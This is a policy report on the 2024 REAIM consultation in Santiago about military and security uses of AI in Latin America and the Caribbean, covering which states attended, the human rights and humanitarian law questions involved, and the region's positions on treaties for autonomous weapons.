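# The REAIM consultation on military AI for Latin America and the Caribbean

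## What the Santiago consultation was and who took part

On 13 and 14 June 2024, officials from 13 or 14 Latin American and Caribbean states (the records differ) met in Santiago, Chile, to discuss the use of artificial intelligence (AI) by armed forces and security agencies. Chile, Costa Rica, the Netherlands and South Korea hosted the meeting. It was the last of five regional consultations before the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits in 2023. The summits are held outside the United Nations, and the documents that states endorse there are not legally binding.

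### The Hague summit and its Call to Action

The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the first summit, in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea's foreign minister as co-host. This carried out a Dutch parliamentary motion of April 2019. The Government of the Netherlands, in *About REAIM 2023*, described the aim as a common understanding of military AI among governments, industry, civil society and researchers. The two Dutch ministers reported the results that June in a letter to the lower house of parliament, held in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023) file. By their count, about 2,000 people from more than 100 countries took part, and 80 countries sent delegations. Outside organisations ran most of the at least 45 break-out sessions, on subjects that included drone swarms, nuclear command and control, cyber defence and gender bias in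 AI.

Government representatives at the summit agreed a joint Call to Action, which makes mild requests. It asks states to continue the discussion with everyone concerned, build their knowledge through research and training, and write national strategies for responsible military AI. It asks companies to share good practice, within the limits of national security and commercial confidentiality, and researchers to study how people and machines work together in military settings. Paragraph 15 is the most relevant to Latin America and the Caribbean (REAIM, 2023). It acknowledges that states differ in how they introduce military AI, and calls for international exchange so that all states, "especially developing countries", can benefit from the opportunities and deal with the risks.

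Sources differ on the number of endorsements. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* gives 57 states a month after the event, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. A Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, gives more than 60. According to the same report, human rights experts and academics mainly objected that the text was not legally binding and left out concerns such as AI-guided drones. The Dutch ministers saw it as a first step and stressed that both the United States and China had joined.

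The United States put forward its own framework at the summit, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It is easy to confuse with the Call to Action. Golsworthy Miranda and Caroca Valencia (2025), in *Uso responsable de la inteligencia artificial en el empleo militar*, an article in the Chilean army's journal, present the points of the Call to Action as part of the American declaration. Chile endorsed the Call to Action, as its Ministry of Foreign Affairs noted in *Opinión de Chile sobre la inteligencia artificial en el ámbito militar*, its 2025 submission to the UN.

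### Why there were five regional meetings

South Korea announced at the end of the Hague summit that it would organise the next one. In their letter, the Dutch ministers said their ultimate goal was international agreement on norms for military AI, based on existing international law. Before the second summit, they wanted regional meetings to spread knowledge of the technology's risks and uses, start discussion of why international agreements matter, and help set the summit's agenda. They also planned to keep in touch with countries that had not yet felt able to join the Call to Action. They promised money for regional courses in which the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva organisation best known for mediating in armed conflicts, would train government officials who could then train others.

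South Korea described the purpose in similar terms. According to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *REAIM Regional Consultations (ASIA) Held on February 26-27* (2024), Youn Jong Kwon, the director-general for non-proliferation and nuclear affairs, used the opening meeting in Singapore to call for norms that weigh the benefits of military AI as well as its risks. The Korean government (2024) promised in a press release of 17 June, after the Santiago meeting, to use the opinions gathered in the five regions in its preparations for Seoul.

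| Region | Place | Dates in 2024 | Regional co-hosts and partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Singapore | 26–27 February | Singapore; S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies |
| South East Europe, the Middle East, the South Caucasus and Central Asia | Istanbul | 22–23 May | Türkiye; National Defence University of Türkiye |
| Europe and North America | Online | 30 May | None |
| Africa | Nairobi | 5–6 June | Kenya; Kenya Defence Forces and National Defence University–Kenya |
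| Latin America and the Caribbean | Santiago | 13–14 June | Chile and Costa Rica; Law Faculty of the University of Chile |

*The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance*, by Yasmin Afina, gives the fullest account of the series. Afina is a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous institute within the UN, and she attended all five meetings. The Dutch and South Korean governments help fund her programme there. She gives each consultation a single date, 14 June for Santiago, because the day before each of the four in-person meetings was spent on a separate exercise.

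### Legal terms and UN bodies

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States have not agreed on a legal definition. The main forum for the subject is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. The treaty's group of governmental experts discusses lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva. The subject also comes before the UN General Assembly's First Committee in New York, which deals with disarmament and international security and where every member state has a vote.

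REAIM covers more military uses of AI than the CCW group. The Dutch ministers listed data analysis, decision support and surveillance as uses outside the group's mandate. They added that REAIM was not an alternative forum for formal talks or decisions on autonomous weapons. A government could therefore attend a REAIM meeting without changing its position in the CCW talks in Geneva.

International humanitarian law and international human rights law both recur in these discussions. Humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict. For example, it obliges commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants, and forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Human rights law protects individuals from abuse by states, in both peace and war. The difference matters most in the use of lethal force. A soldier in an armed conflict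 may attack an enemy combatant who poses no immediate threat, whereas a police officer may normally use lethal force only as a last resort, to protect life. The rules for an AI system that picks out suspects or targets may therefore depend on who uses it and against whom.

### The two days in Santiago

The Korean government described four equal co-hosts, but Chile's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that it organised the workshop with its Costa Rican counterpart and that the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored it. The Centre for Studies in Law, Technology and Society, part of the University of Chile's law faculty, and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue helped to organise the event.

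On 13 June the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue led a forecasting exercise for the participants and some additional observers. Officials worked through the policy problems in specific situations and the practical responses open to them. Afina gives examples of topics from the series as a whole but does not say which cities they were used in. They include buying AI systems for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance from abroad, making military decisions under high tension and time pressure, and decision-support systems for law enforcement that were trained on public databases and synthetic data (computer-generated data used in place of real records).

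The consultation proper followed on 14 June. States presented their national views and priorities, and experts contributed to the discussion. The organisers had designed the day for exchange, and six questions framed it, as they did at the other regional meetings:

- What are the region's main challenges in using AI responsibly in the military domain and, where applicable, in security more broadly?
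- What helps or hinders regional and international cooperation on the subject?
- How does the region view the application of international humanitarian law to military AI, and what stands in the way?
- How are states putting responsible military AI into practice, and which good practices can they share?
- What should international discussions deal with first, and what difficulties does the region face there?
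- What should come next in the governance of military AI?

Only the opening question reaches beyond the military, and humanitarian law is the only body of law named. This was an imperfect fit for Santiago, because the organisers had widened the agenda there, and nowhere else, to include law enforcement, border security and action against transnational organised crime. Chile called the event a regional workshop on the responsible use of AI "in the military domain and in security in general". Afina attributes the change to the prominence of criminal organisations and other armed groups in the region's security landscape. Costa Rica, one of the hosts, also had its own reason to look beyond the armed forces, because it abolished its army in 1948 and leaves its security to police and border forces. The wider agenda made human rights law more central to the discussion, since most policing takes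 place outside armed conflict.

### Which states came

The Korean government listed 14 participating states from the region three days after the meeting. Chile's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in its submission the following year, listed 13 of them, omitting Peru. Neither government has explained the difference. Peru probably attended, since the Korean list was made so soon after the meeting, but the evidence is a single record, and the Chilean list comes from a host. The table compares the Korean list with the region's 33 states.

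| Part of the region | Present | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| South America (12 states) | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador, Paraguay, Peru (Korean list only), Uruguay | Bolivia, Guyana, Suriname, Venezuela |
| Mexico and Central America (8) | Costa Rica, El Salvador, Mexico | Belize, Guatemala, Honduras, Nicaragua, Panama |
| Caribbean islands (13) | Dominican Republic, Jamaica, Trinidad and Tobago | Antigua and Barbuda, Bahamas, Barbados, Cuba, Dominica, Grenada, Haiti, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines |

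Fewer than half of the region's governments took part, though they included its largest countries. Seven or eight of South America's 12 states attended, as did three of the Caribbean's 13 island states. Of the 14 sovereign members of the Caribbean Community, the regional bloc, only Jamaica and Trinidad and Tobago took part. Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela, the governments most at odds with Washington, were absent. So were Haiti, where gangs controlled much of the capital in 2024, and Honduras and Guatemala, which also have serious gang violence. Neither list of participants shows who was invited, so an absence may mean that a government refused, lacked the staff or money to travel, or wasn't invited. Statements about what "the region" thinks that are based on this meeting therefore reflect the views of very few small island states.

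The Asian consultation in Singapore had drawn a similar number of countries. RSIS, the school that helped organise it, put the total at 15, including the Netherlands, in its notice *REAIM Regional Consultations Workshop* (2024).

According to the Korean government, the officials in Santiago came from foreign and defence ministries. Chile also brought members of its armed forces. Neither government mentioned interior ministries or police services, which in most countries would buy and run the law enforcement systems that the wider agenda covered. Some delegations may have included such officials under another description.

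### The experts

The records show only a few outside experts in Santiago. The Korean government mentioned specialists from UNIDIR, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue and the region, but did not name the regional ones. Afina attended for UNIDIR, and the University of Chile's centre helped organise the consultation.

Afina also gives a much longer list of organisations, but it combines all the exercises and consultations. It includes the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. It also includes the REAIM Global Commission, an advisory body of prominent figures that the Dutch government had announced in The Hague. Several other organisations are clearly from other regions, including the Organization of Turkic States and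 the African Observatory on Responsible AI. The only Latin American organisation listed is the Fundación para la Paz y la Democracia, a Costa Rican foundation. Santiago is the most likely place for it to have taken part, because Costa Rica was a co-host, but the list does not include the city where it did so.

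## What the states said about crime, human rights and capacity

Most of the governments represented in Santiago, and perhaps all of them, regarded organised crime as their main security problem. Wars between states are rare in the region, so officials were more interested in AI for police work, border security and surveillance than for the battlefield. Afina describes this view as widespread, but she reports positions by region and seldom names the governments that held them, so it is often unclear how many delegations held a given view.

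### Crime as the main threat

Haiti is the extreme case. According to UN News' *‘Wanton, intentional infliction of incredible pain’ by gangs in Haiti* (2026), at least 26 gangs control up to 90 per cent of the capital, Port-au-Prince. Violence in two of its neighbourhoods killed at least 542 people in the three and a half months to 20 June 2026. Brazil, Colombia, Ecuador and Mexico, which all attended the Santiago consultation, also have powerful criminal organisations.

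The description of the region as free of wars needs qualifying. Guyana and Venezuela, which have long disputed the Essequibo region, were both absent. Colombia, which attended, has fought guerrilla groups for decades, so humanitarian law applies to much of the fighting there.

Costa Rica's priority was to encourage peaceful uses of AI. Afina calls it unique in having no army. It was the only such state at the Santiago consultation, but Panama and several eastern Caribbean islands have no army either. An international agreement limited to armed forces would leave out nearly all the AI that these countries' security agencies might use.

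Governments also disagree about where the military domain ends. Some regions include the fight against organised crime in it, while others treat that fight as law enforcement. Afina recommends that states think further about the boundary. Without an agreed one, a rule on "military AI" could cover a surveillance drone that soldiers fly over a gang's territory in one country, but not a drone that police use for the same job in a neighbouring country.

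### Why human rights law matters more here

Humanitarian law covers action against gangs only if it amounts to an armed conflict. Within a single country, the fighting must reach a certain intensity and the gang must be organised enough to be a party to the conflict. Most action against gangs falls below this threshold, so human rights law and national law set the limits on force. The delegations therefore gave human rights law more attention than states in other regions did, except those in Africa.

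The right to life is the part of human rights law that bears most directly on weapons. The American Convention on Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, both prohibit "arbitrary" deprivation of life. *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018 by the Human Rights Committee, the body of independent experts that monitors the Covenant, explains the term. General comments do not bind states, but they carry weight as interpretations of the Covenant.

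According to the Committee, a killing is generally arbitrary if it breaks either international or domestic law. Afina describes an arbitrary killing as one that complies with neither, which is too narrow. A killing that domestic law permits may still be arbitrary if it is unjust, unpredictable, unnecessary or disproportionate, so a government cannot make an AI-assisted killing lawful simply by passing a law that allows it.

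The Human Rights Committee says police may use potentially lethal force only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life or of serious injury. Soldiers on police missions must follow the same rule. This matters in much of Latin America, where governments often send troops against gangs.

The Committee also considers that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions about the right to life, including who is legally responsible for their use. In its view, states should not develop such weapons and put them into operation unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life and other international law. This condition is not a ban, but it requires a state that wants such a weapon to prove that its use would be lawful. It applies in peace as well as in war, so it also covers autonomous weapons used by police.

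Human rights law can also be a reason to use AI. The Committee requires states to take reasonable steps to protect people from foreseeable killings by organised crime, and to reduce the spread of lethal weapons to unauthorised people. A government could argue that better surveillance helps it do both. Human Rights Watch, which opposes autonomous weapons, argues that developing and using AI-based ones would probably require mass surveillance, which harms privacy and is neither necessary nor proportionate. Surveillance is one of the main uses of AI that interested these states, so the conflict with privacy is likely to arise long before anyone uses force.

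The delegations tended to interpret humanitarian law in light of its purpose, which is to limit the effects of war and protect civilians. Many thought that AI makes war even less humane. Elsewhere, according to Afina, governments were more likely to ask what the rules permit and how to comply with them. Both approaches start from the same treaties and are most likely to lead to different answers where the rules are unclear, for instance on how thoroughly a commander must check a computer's recommendation before relying on it.

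### An illustration: one system, two sets of rules

Suppose a government buys a system that uses drone video and mobile phone records to score how likely each person is to belong to a particular armed group. One night it gives a high score to a man asleep in a house, with a family next door. The table lists real rules relevant to this hypothetical case.

| Question | Armed conflict with the group | Police operation against a gang |
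|---|---|---|
| Whom may the forces shoot? | Fighters, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting | Only someone who poses an imminent threat to life or of serious injury |
| Is membership enough? | Yes, if the man's continuing role is to fight | No |
| May they attack him in his sleep? | Generally yes | No |
| What if he runs away? | They may still attack, unless he surrenders | They may not use lethal force unless he poses a serious and imminent threat |
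| What about the family next door? | Expected harm to them must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and the forces must take feasible precautions | The police must plan the operation to minimise the risk to life |
| What if they doubt who he is? | They must presume that he is a civilian | They may investigate, but the doubt gives them no ground for lethal force |

In the armed conflict, the score is relevant to the legal question but does not settle it. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009) sets out the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets humanitarian law. Under that position, a member of an armed group loses protection from attack continuously only if he has a "continuous combat function", so someone who only raises money for the group remains a civilian. In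 the police operation, the score might justify surveillance or help to obtain an arrest warrant. Even a perfectly accurate score could not justify shooting the man, because belonging to a gang is not an imminent threat to anyone's life.

Human rights law still applies in the armed conflict, although the Human Rights Committee accepts that killings consistent with humanitarian law are generally not arbitrary. The Committee also expects states to generally disclose their criteria for lethal attacks and how they identify targets. For this system, that would mean explaining what the score measures and how commanders use it.

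### The spread of AI to armed and criminal groups

States in the region particularly emphasised the danger that AI will spread to non-state armed groups and strengthen organised crime. Participants in the five consultations gave two examples of misuse: hired hackers using generative AI to write or improve malware, and groups converting commercial drones. Cheap products and freely available AI models make both easier.

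Evidence on drones has grown since the meeting. InSight Crime, which investigates organised crime in the Americas, has followed the subject closely. Jaramillo (2025), in *Drones Fuel Criminal Arms Race in Latin America*, found that criminal groups increasingly use drones to confront security forces, carry contraband and intimidate communities. By August 2026, McDermott and Bonello (2026), in *The InSight Take*, described a drone unit in Mexico's Jalisco cartel, drones in gang warfare in Rio de Janeiro and surveillance drones flown by the ELN, a Colombian guerrilla group. Some groups fit commercial drones with improvised explosives to attack rivals, security forces and civilians. Amaya (2026), in *Drones are becoming organized crime’s weapon of choice in Latin America*, described a raid by about 2,500 police officers, soldiers and snipers who were targeted with a bomb from the air. Horrell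 (2026), in *Cheap Drones Are A Costly Problem For Governments in Latin America*, reported that Mexico, Colombia and Brazil are among the countries trying to counter such drones.

A person can fly a drone and drop a bomb from it without AI. These attacks are therefore better evidence for the delegations' general fear that criminals quickly adopt cheap technology with military uses than for the specific fear about AI.

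Controls on access would have drawbacks for the same governments, because small states benefit from cheap equipment and open AI models too. Afina warns that measures against misuse must not unfairly disadvantage states with few resources. Some delegations also worried that prohibitions could hold back their own forces in fighting groups that already use AI.

When discussing armed groups, states in Latin America and the Caribbean focused mostly on law enforcement. African states and the states that met in Istanbul, including those from the Middle East, were also worried about these groups. African states relied on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which includes a right to national and international peace and security, and considered the wider effects on trade and on economic and social rights. In Istanbul, states mainly discussed how to hold armed groups liable, how to collect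 evidence in places that investigators cannot reach, and how to compensate civilian victims.

### Cyber defence, training and development

According to Afina, AI already plays a critical role in the region's cyber defence, particularly where states have too few specialists to deal with increasingly sophisticated attacks by armed groups and criminals. AI systems can detect unusual network activity much faster than people can, and can sometimes respond without waiting for human approval. Some states argued that involving a human in each decision may be neither feasible nor desirable in cyber defence. Smaller states saw similar benefits in surveillance.

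Afina does not name the countries or systems, so it is hard to judge how well this works. AI can replace only some of the missing staff, because someone still has to choose, test and supervise it. Participants across the five consultations raised related problems: dependence on foreign suppliers, a shortage of local data, and users who trust a system's output without understanding its limits. A government with few specialists would find it hard to deal with any of these.

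This helps to explain the interest in training. The Organization of American States (OAS), which includes most countries of the Americas, has run cyber security courses that many states found extremely useful, and they wanted it to cover AI as well. The OAS would be a practical choice because its members include most of the Caribbean island states missing from Santiago. Some participants in the series also praised UNIDIR's courses for diplomats, although UNIDIR itself reported this praise.

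Most states in the series also wanted training across government, beyond the foreign and defence ministries that usually deal with military AI. In Latin America and the Caribbean, the training would have to include interior ministries and police forces.

States in the region were also particularly concerned about the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's 2030 targets on matters such as poverty, health and education) and about political, economic, social and cultural rights. The report does not explain in detail how military AI would affect them. One possible way, which Afina mentions for all regions, is that armed groups with AI could disrupt trade and damage the economy, leaving governments with less money, including for using AI responsibly.

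### Foreign help in the Caribbean

Some small Caribbean states have agreed to let major powers intervene to help them fight crime. These operations do not always involve force. The major powers often say they use AI in them but reveal very little about how. Afina concludes that this creates an imbalance of power and prevents anyone from holding those powers to account for their use of the technology. She suggests transparency standards for transnational operations but does not name the states involved or say what the standards should contain.

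The Human Rights Committee requires a government to take appropriate measures to protect people from killings by other states operating on its territory. It also holds that a state has duties towards people abroad when its activities affect their right to life in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. The host government can hardly protect people without knowing which systems its partner uses, what data they draw on and who makes the decisions. It would also need access to the records after a death. The United States is the most likely partner, and it has long rejected the view that the Covenant binds it outside its own territory. A specific agreement between the two governments would therefore be more useful to a small state than an appeal to the Covenant.

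Private companies make accountability harder still. Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026) describes how a foreign contractor is using explosive drones in a campaign against gangs in Haiti. Gang members and victims' relatives told the newspaper that the campaign has killed hundreds of civilians. Gang members have an interest in a high figure, and neither they nor the families are well placed to count all the dead. If a state authorises a company to use lethal force, the Committee holds the state responsible for any breach of the right to life. The state must strictly limit the company's powers and monitor its conduct.

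### Whether developers could become lawful targets

Some Latin American, Caribbean and Asian states wanted technology companies to know more about the law. They suggested that companies consider whether developing systems for a war effort could count as direct participation in hostilities, which would make the developers lawful targets. Later, on 31 March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, the Iranian Revolutionary Guards declared 18 American technology companies "legitimate targets".

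Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Melzer sets three conditions, and an act must meet all of them:

- It is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from attack.
- It causes that harm directly, in one step, or forms an integral part of a specific military operation that does so.
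- Its purpose is to support one party to the conflict by harming another.

Most developers do not meet the second condition. Research, design and production build an army's capacity to do harm, but someone else must use the product in an operation. For the same reason, a worker in an ammunition factory remains a civilian. The ICRC's guidance is not binding, and the experts it consulted had some doubts about extreme cases, such as nuclear weapons scientists in the Second World War. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt would give more weight to how critical a person's work is to the use of force, which could expose more specialists to attack.

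In Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (2026), Feyza Gül Keskin Kalyon applies the three conditions to Palantir, an American company whose software helps the US military identify targets. She concludes that most of its employees remain protected, including engineers who work on its general AI infrastructure. Those who help run the software during live operations and supply intelligence for attacks may lose protection while they do so. She would include in this group an engineer who supports a continuing campaign without knowing which strikes will follow. Her reading is arguably broader than the ICRC's test, which requires a link to a specific operation.

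The states' warning therefore applies to a small group of people who help to operate these systems, not to developers in general. Even protected employees may be in danger, because a company's buildings or servers can become military objectives. An attacker would then have to count the expected civilian deaths when judging whether the attack was proportionate, but the attack might still be lawful.

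In a police operation outside armed conflict, the question does not arise, because nobody is a lawful military target. Cyber defence is less clear. Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues conclude in *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations* (2025) that making and selling cyber tools is not direct participation in hostilities, but that defending military networks could be. They also consider a company that protects an electricity supplier during an armed conflict. Its staff may not know whether the hackers are criminals or a party to the conflict, so they may be unable to tell whether their work has any connection with the fighting. In cases of doubt, the law requires anyone considering an attack on the staff to presume that they are protected civilians.

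## The region's positions on autonomous weapons and the UN debates

The delegations in Santiago agreed that organised crime was the main threat, but they wanted different things from international rules. Afina describes two main blocs. Brazil, Chile, Mexico and some others put legal requirements and technical solutions first, while Costa Rica and others prioritised a political process leading to new norms. Other states, which she does not name, also thought regulation was much needed but feared that prohibitions would eventually hinder them in fighting armed groups that may already use AI.

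She gives few reasons for these positions, so what follows is partly inference. A government that already accepts humanitarian and human rights law mostly needs to know whether a particular system can comply with them. It can find out through testing and audits, which it can start at home without waiting for a treaty. Costa Rica has no army to equip, and its influence comes from diplomacy. Costa Rican ambassador Elayne Whyte Gómez presided over the UN negotiations that produced the nuclear weapons ban treaty in 2017. The states worried about prohibitions were thinking of an enemy that signs no treaties, so a ban would restrict only the government.

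Afina considers these approaches compatible and notes that some governments combine them. None of the approaches rejects regulation. In the consultation for Europe and North America, by contrast, some states did not want even a document that might lead to a treaty.

### Would a ban hinder the fight against armed groups?

A ban on autonomous weapons would have little effect on surveillance. A drone that films a street and software that flags a suspicious boat are not autonomous weapons systems, because they do not attack anything. Most cyber defence is also outside the definition. A program that blocks hostile traffic without waiting for approval is autonomous, but it is not a weapon. Software that attacks the intruder's computers in return is harder to classify, although the CCW talks concern lethal systems.

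The proposals with the most support in Geneva are also narrower than a general ban. In a working paper to the CCW (2025), 42 parties to the treaty endorsed a "two-tier" approach, which would prohibit some lethal autonomous weapons and restrict the design and use of others. Among the region's needs, such rules would most directly affect defence against drones. Human approval may take too long when drones are incoming, but a system that shoots them down on its own is an autonomous weapon. Under a two-tier agreement, it would probably face restrictions rather than a ban, because the main proposals for prohibition concern weapons that people cannot adequately control or that target people.

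The CCW also applies only to armed conflict, including civil wars, so a new protocol would not normally cover a police operation against a gang. In such operations, human rights limits on lethal force already prohibit most of what a ban would.

Some delegations' fear of prohibitions is more reasonable if it concerns broader measures. Some states in the five consultations wanted a treaty on military AI as a whole, and strict export controls could make cheap equipment harder to obtain. Afina does not record which prohibitions the worried delegations had in mind.

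Supporters of regulation cite the same armed groups as a reason for it. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons expresses concern about proliferation "to unauthorized recipients and non-State actors", according to *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty. A ban would not bind a cartel, but it could reduce the number of purpose-built weapons that someone might steal or sell. It would do much less to limit commercial drones fitted with improvised bombs and freely available software.

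The ICRC (2026) argues for acting early and points to the CCW's own ban on blinding lasers, which came before the weapons were widely used. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because blinding lasers were a specialised weapon, whereas the components of an autonomous drone have many civilian uses.

### The Belén Communiqué and the CARICOM declaration

Afina attributes very few views on autonomous weapons specifically to Latin America and the Caribbean. She reports that participants from all regions drew attention to the UN's work on the subject, and she mentions the Belén Communiqué only in a list of parallel initiatives. The region's own documents are a better guide to its positions.

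Costa Rica hosted a regional conference on autonomous weapons on 23 and 24 February 2023, a week after the REAIM summit in The Hague. Nearly all the region's states took part. Their communiqué calls for the urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations on autonomy in weapons systems. The communiqué is not binding, but it goes much further than the Hague Call to Action, which proposes no treaty.

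The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) adopted a separate declaration at a conference in Port of Spain, Trinidad and Tobago, in September 2023. The declaration also supports a binding instrument that combines prohibitions with regulations. It is particularly useful because so few CARICOM states went to Santiago.

Both texts predate the Santiago consultation and accept that some weapons should be illegal. The worries about prohibitions that Afina recorded in 2024 do not necessarily contradict them, because a government could support a ban in principle and still want it narrow enough not to affect its operations against armed groups.

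### What the region's states signed in Geneva and New York

Before either conference, several Latin American governments already wanted a CCW protocol. Ten delegations, including Argentina, Costa Rica, Guatemala, Panama and Uruguay, set out a route to one in the CCW's *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). In 2023 a larger group, which Colombia, Ecuador, El Salvador and Peru had joined, submitted a draft protocol. The draft centred on meaningful human control, the idea that people must understand and influence a weapon enough to remain responsible for what it does.

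Another paper, submitted to the CCW in 2022, had wider support in the region. Its 23 signatories wanted the expert group to acknowledge "the centrality of the human element in the use of force" and the difficulty of keeping human control and judgement over autonomous weapons. Chile and Mexico signed this paper but not the roadmap, while Costa Rica signed both. This pattern fits Afina's distinction between the two blocs. Brazil signed neither, perhaps because a Brazilian diplomat chaired the expert group that year.

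In 2024 the UN Secretary-General collected governments' views on autonomous weapons. His report includes a joint reply from the members of the Ibero-American summits, which are 19 Latin American states plus Andorra, Portugal and Spain. Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela joined the reply, although none of them had attended the Santiago consultation.

The November 2025 working paper went furthest towards negotiations. Its 42 parties, supported by two observer states, said they were ready to negotiate within the CCW on the basis of the expert group's "rolling text", a draft that the chair revised after each round of discussion. They called the text a work in progress but a sufficient starting point, and noted growing agreement on "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

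The table shows which of the 14 states on the Korean list of Santiago participants joined each document. The last column covers a separate UN request for views on other military uses of AI.

| State | Protocol roadmap, 2022 | Human control paper, 2022 | Joint reply on autonomous weapons, 2024 | Ready to negotiate, 2025 | Reply on wider military AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
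| Brazil | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chile | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Colombia | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Costa Rica | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dominican Republic | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ecuador | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| El Salvador | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jamaica | No | No | No | No | No |
| Mexico | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paraguay | No | No | Yes | No | No |
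| Peru | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trinidad and Tobago | No | No | No | No | No |
| Uruguay | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Ten of the 14 countries at the Santiago consultation were ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons by November 2025, as were Guatemala and Panama, which had not attended. Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Costa Rica all signed, so their different emphases in Santiago did not prevent a common position.

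Argentina moved the other way, helping to write the 2022 roadmap but not signing the 2025 paper. President Javier Milei, who took office in December 2023, brought the country much closer to the United States, which may explain the shift. The blanks for Jamaica and Trinidad and Tobago are weaker evidence of their views, since CARICOM had already declared its support for a treaty and most of its members do not belong to the CCW.

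### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. According to Stop Killer Robots (2023), the resolution built on a 2022 joint statement by 70 states and put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2024. In October 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the ICRC had jointly asked states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument".

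The 2024 resolution passed the First Committee on 5 November by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. It also arranged talks in New York in 2025 that were open to all states for the first time, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). These talks were separate from REAIM's New York consultation that December. The full Assembly confirmed the resolution on 2 December 2024 with 166 votes in favour, up from 152 in 2023. Grenada was one of five states whose votes raised the total from 161 in committee to 166 in the Assembly, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a forum post.

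No state in the region voted against it. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) names Belarus, North Korea and Russia as the opponents and lists 15 abstentions. Nicaragua was the only country in the region to abstain, although it had joined the Ibero-American reply earlier that year.

The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) asked the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations. The First Committee approved the draft that year by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Six of the draft's 21 initial sponsors were from the region. Brazil, Costa Rica and Mexico had attended the Santiago consultation, but Cuba, Guatemala and Venezuela had not, so a country's absence from Santiago did not show that it was indifferent to autonomous weapons.

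Support recovered in the latest vote, in autumn 2026. Probably 163 states voted in favour, the figure given in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

These majorities show broad support for continuing the work, but a vote for a resolution does not commit a government to a particular ban. The 2025 working paper is stronger evidence because its signatories stated what they were ready to negotiate and where.

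### Why the choice of forum matters

| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | 128 parties, with other states as observers | By consensus | Protocols that bind the states accepting them |
| General Assembly | All 193 UN members | By vote | Non-binding resolutions, or a mandate for treaty negotiations |
| REAIM | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society | Each government chooses whether to endorse a text | Non-binding documents |

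Afina reports that some participants in the 2024 consultations favoured a CCW protocol, while others criticised the treaty's limited membership. Some found talks outside the UN more flexible and inclusive, but others feared that they would undermine the UN's work.

The main military powers belong to the CCW, so a protocol they accepted could affect the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons. But each of them can also block a protocol. In a statement to the CCW, Brazil (2025) complained that procedural deadlock had prevented substantive discussions and called for the political will to overcome it.

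A majority in the General Assembly could start treaty negotiations without the objectors' consent, as it did for the nuclear weapons ban. No nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons could have the same problem. The Assembly also appeals to most CARICOM states because they have a vote there. It can consider human rights and policing, which matter greatly in this region and which a protocol limited to armed conflict would largely leave out.

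Under a less familiar procedure in Article 8 of the CCW, a state or group of states can send the Secretary-General a proposal to negotiate a protocol, and the Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). If a majority agree, currently at least 65, a negotiating conference must follow, and a single objector could not block it. The conference would be open to states outside the treaty. The 42 parties behind the 2025 paper would need the support of at least 23 more.

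### The Geneva talks in 2026

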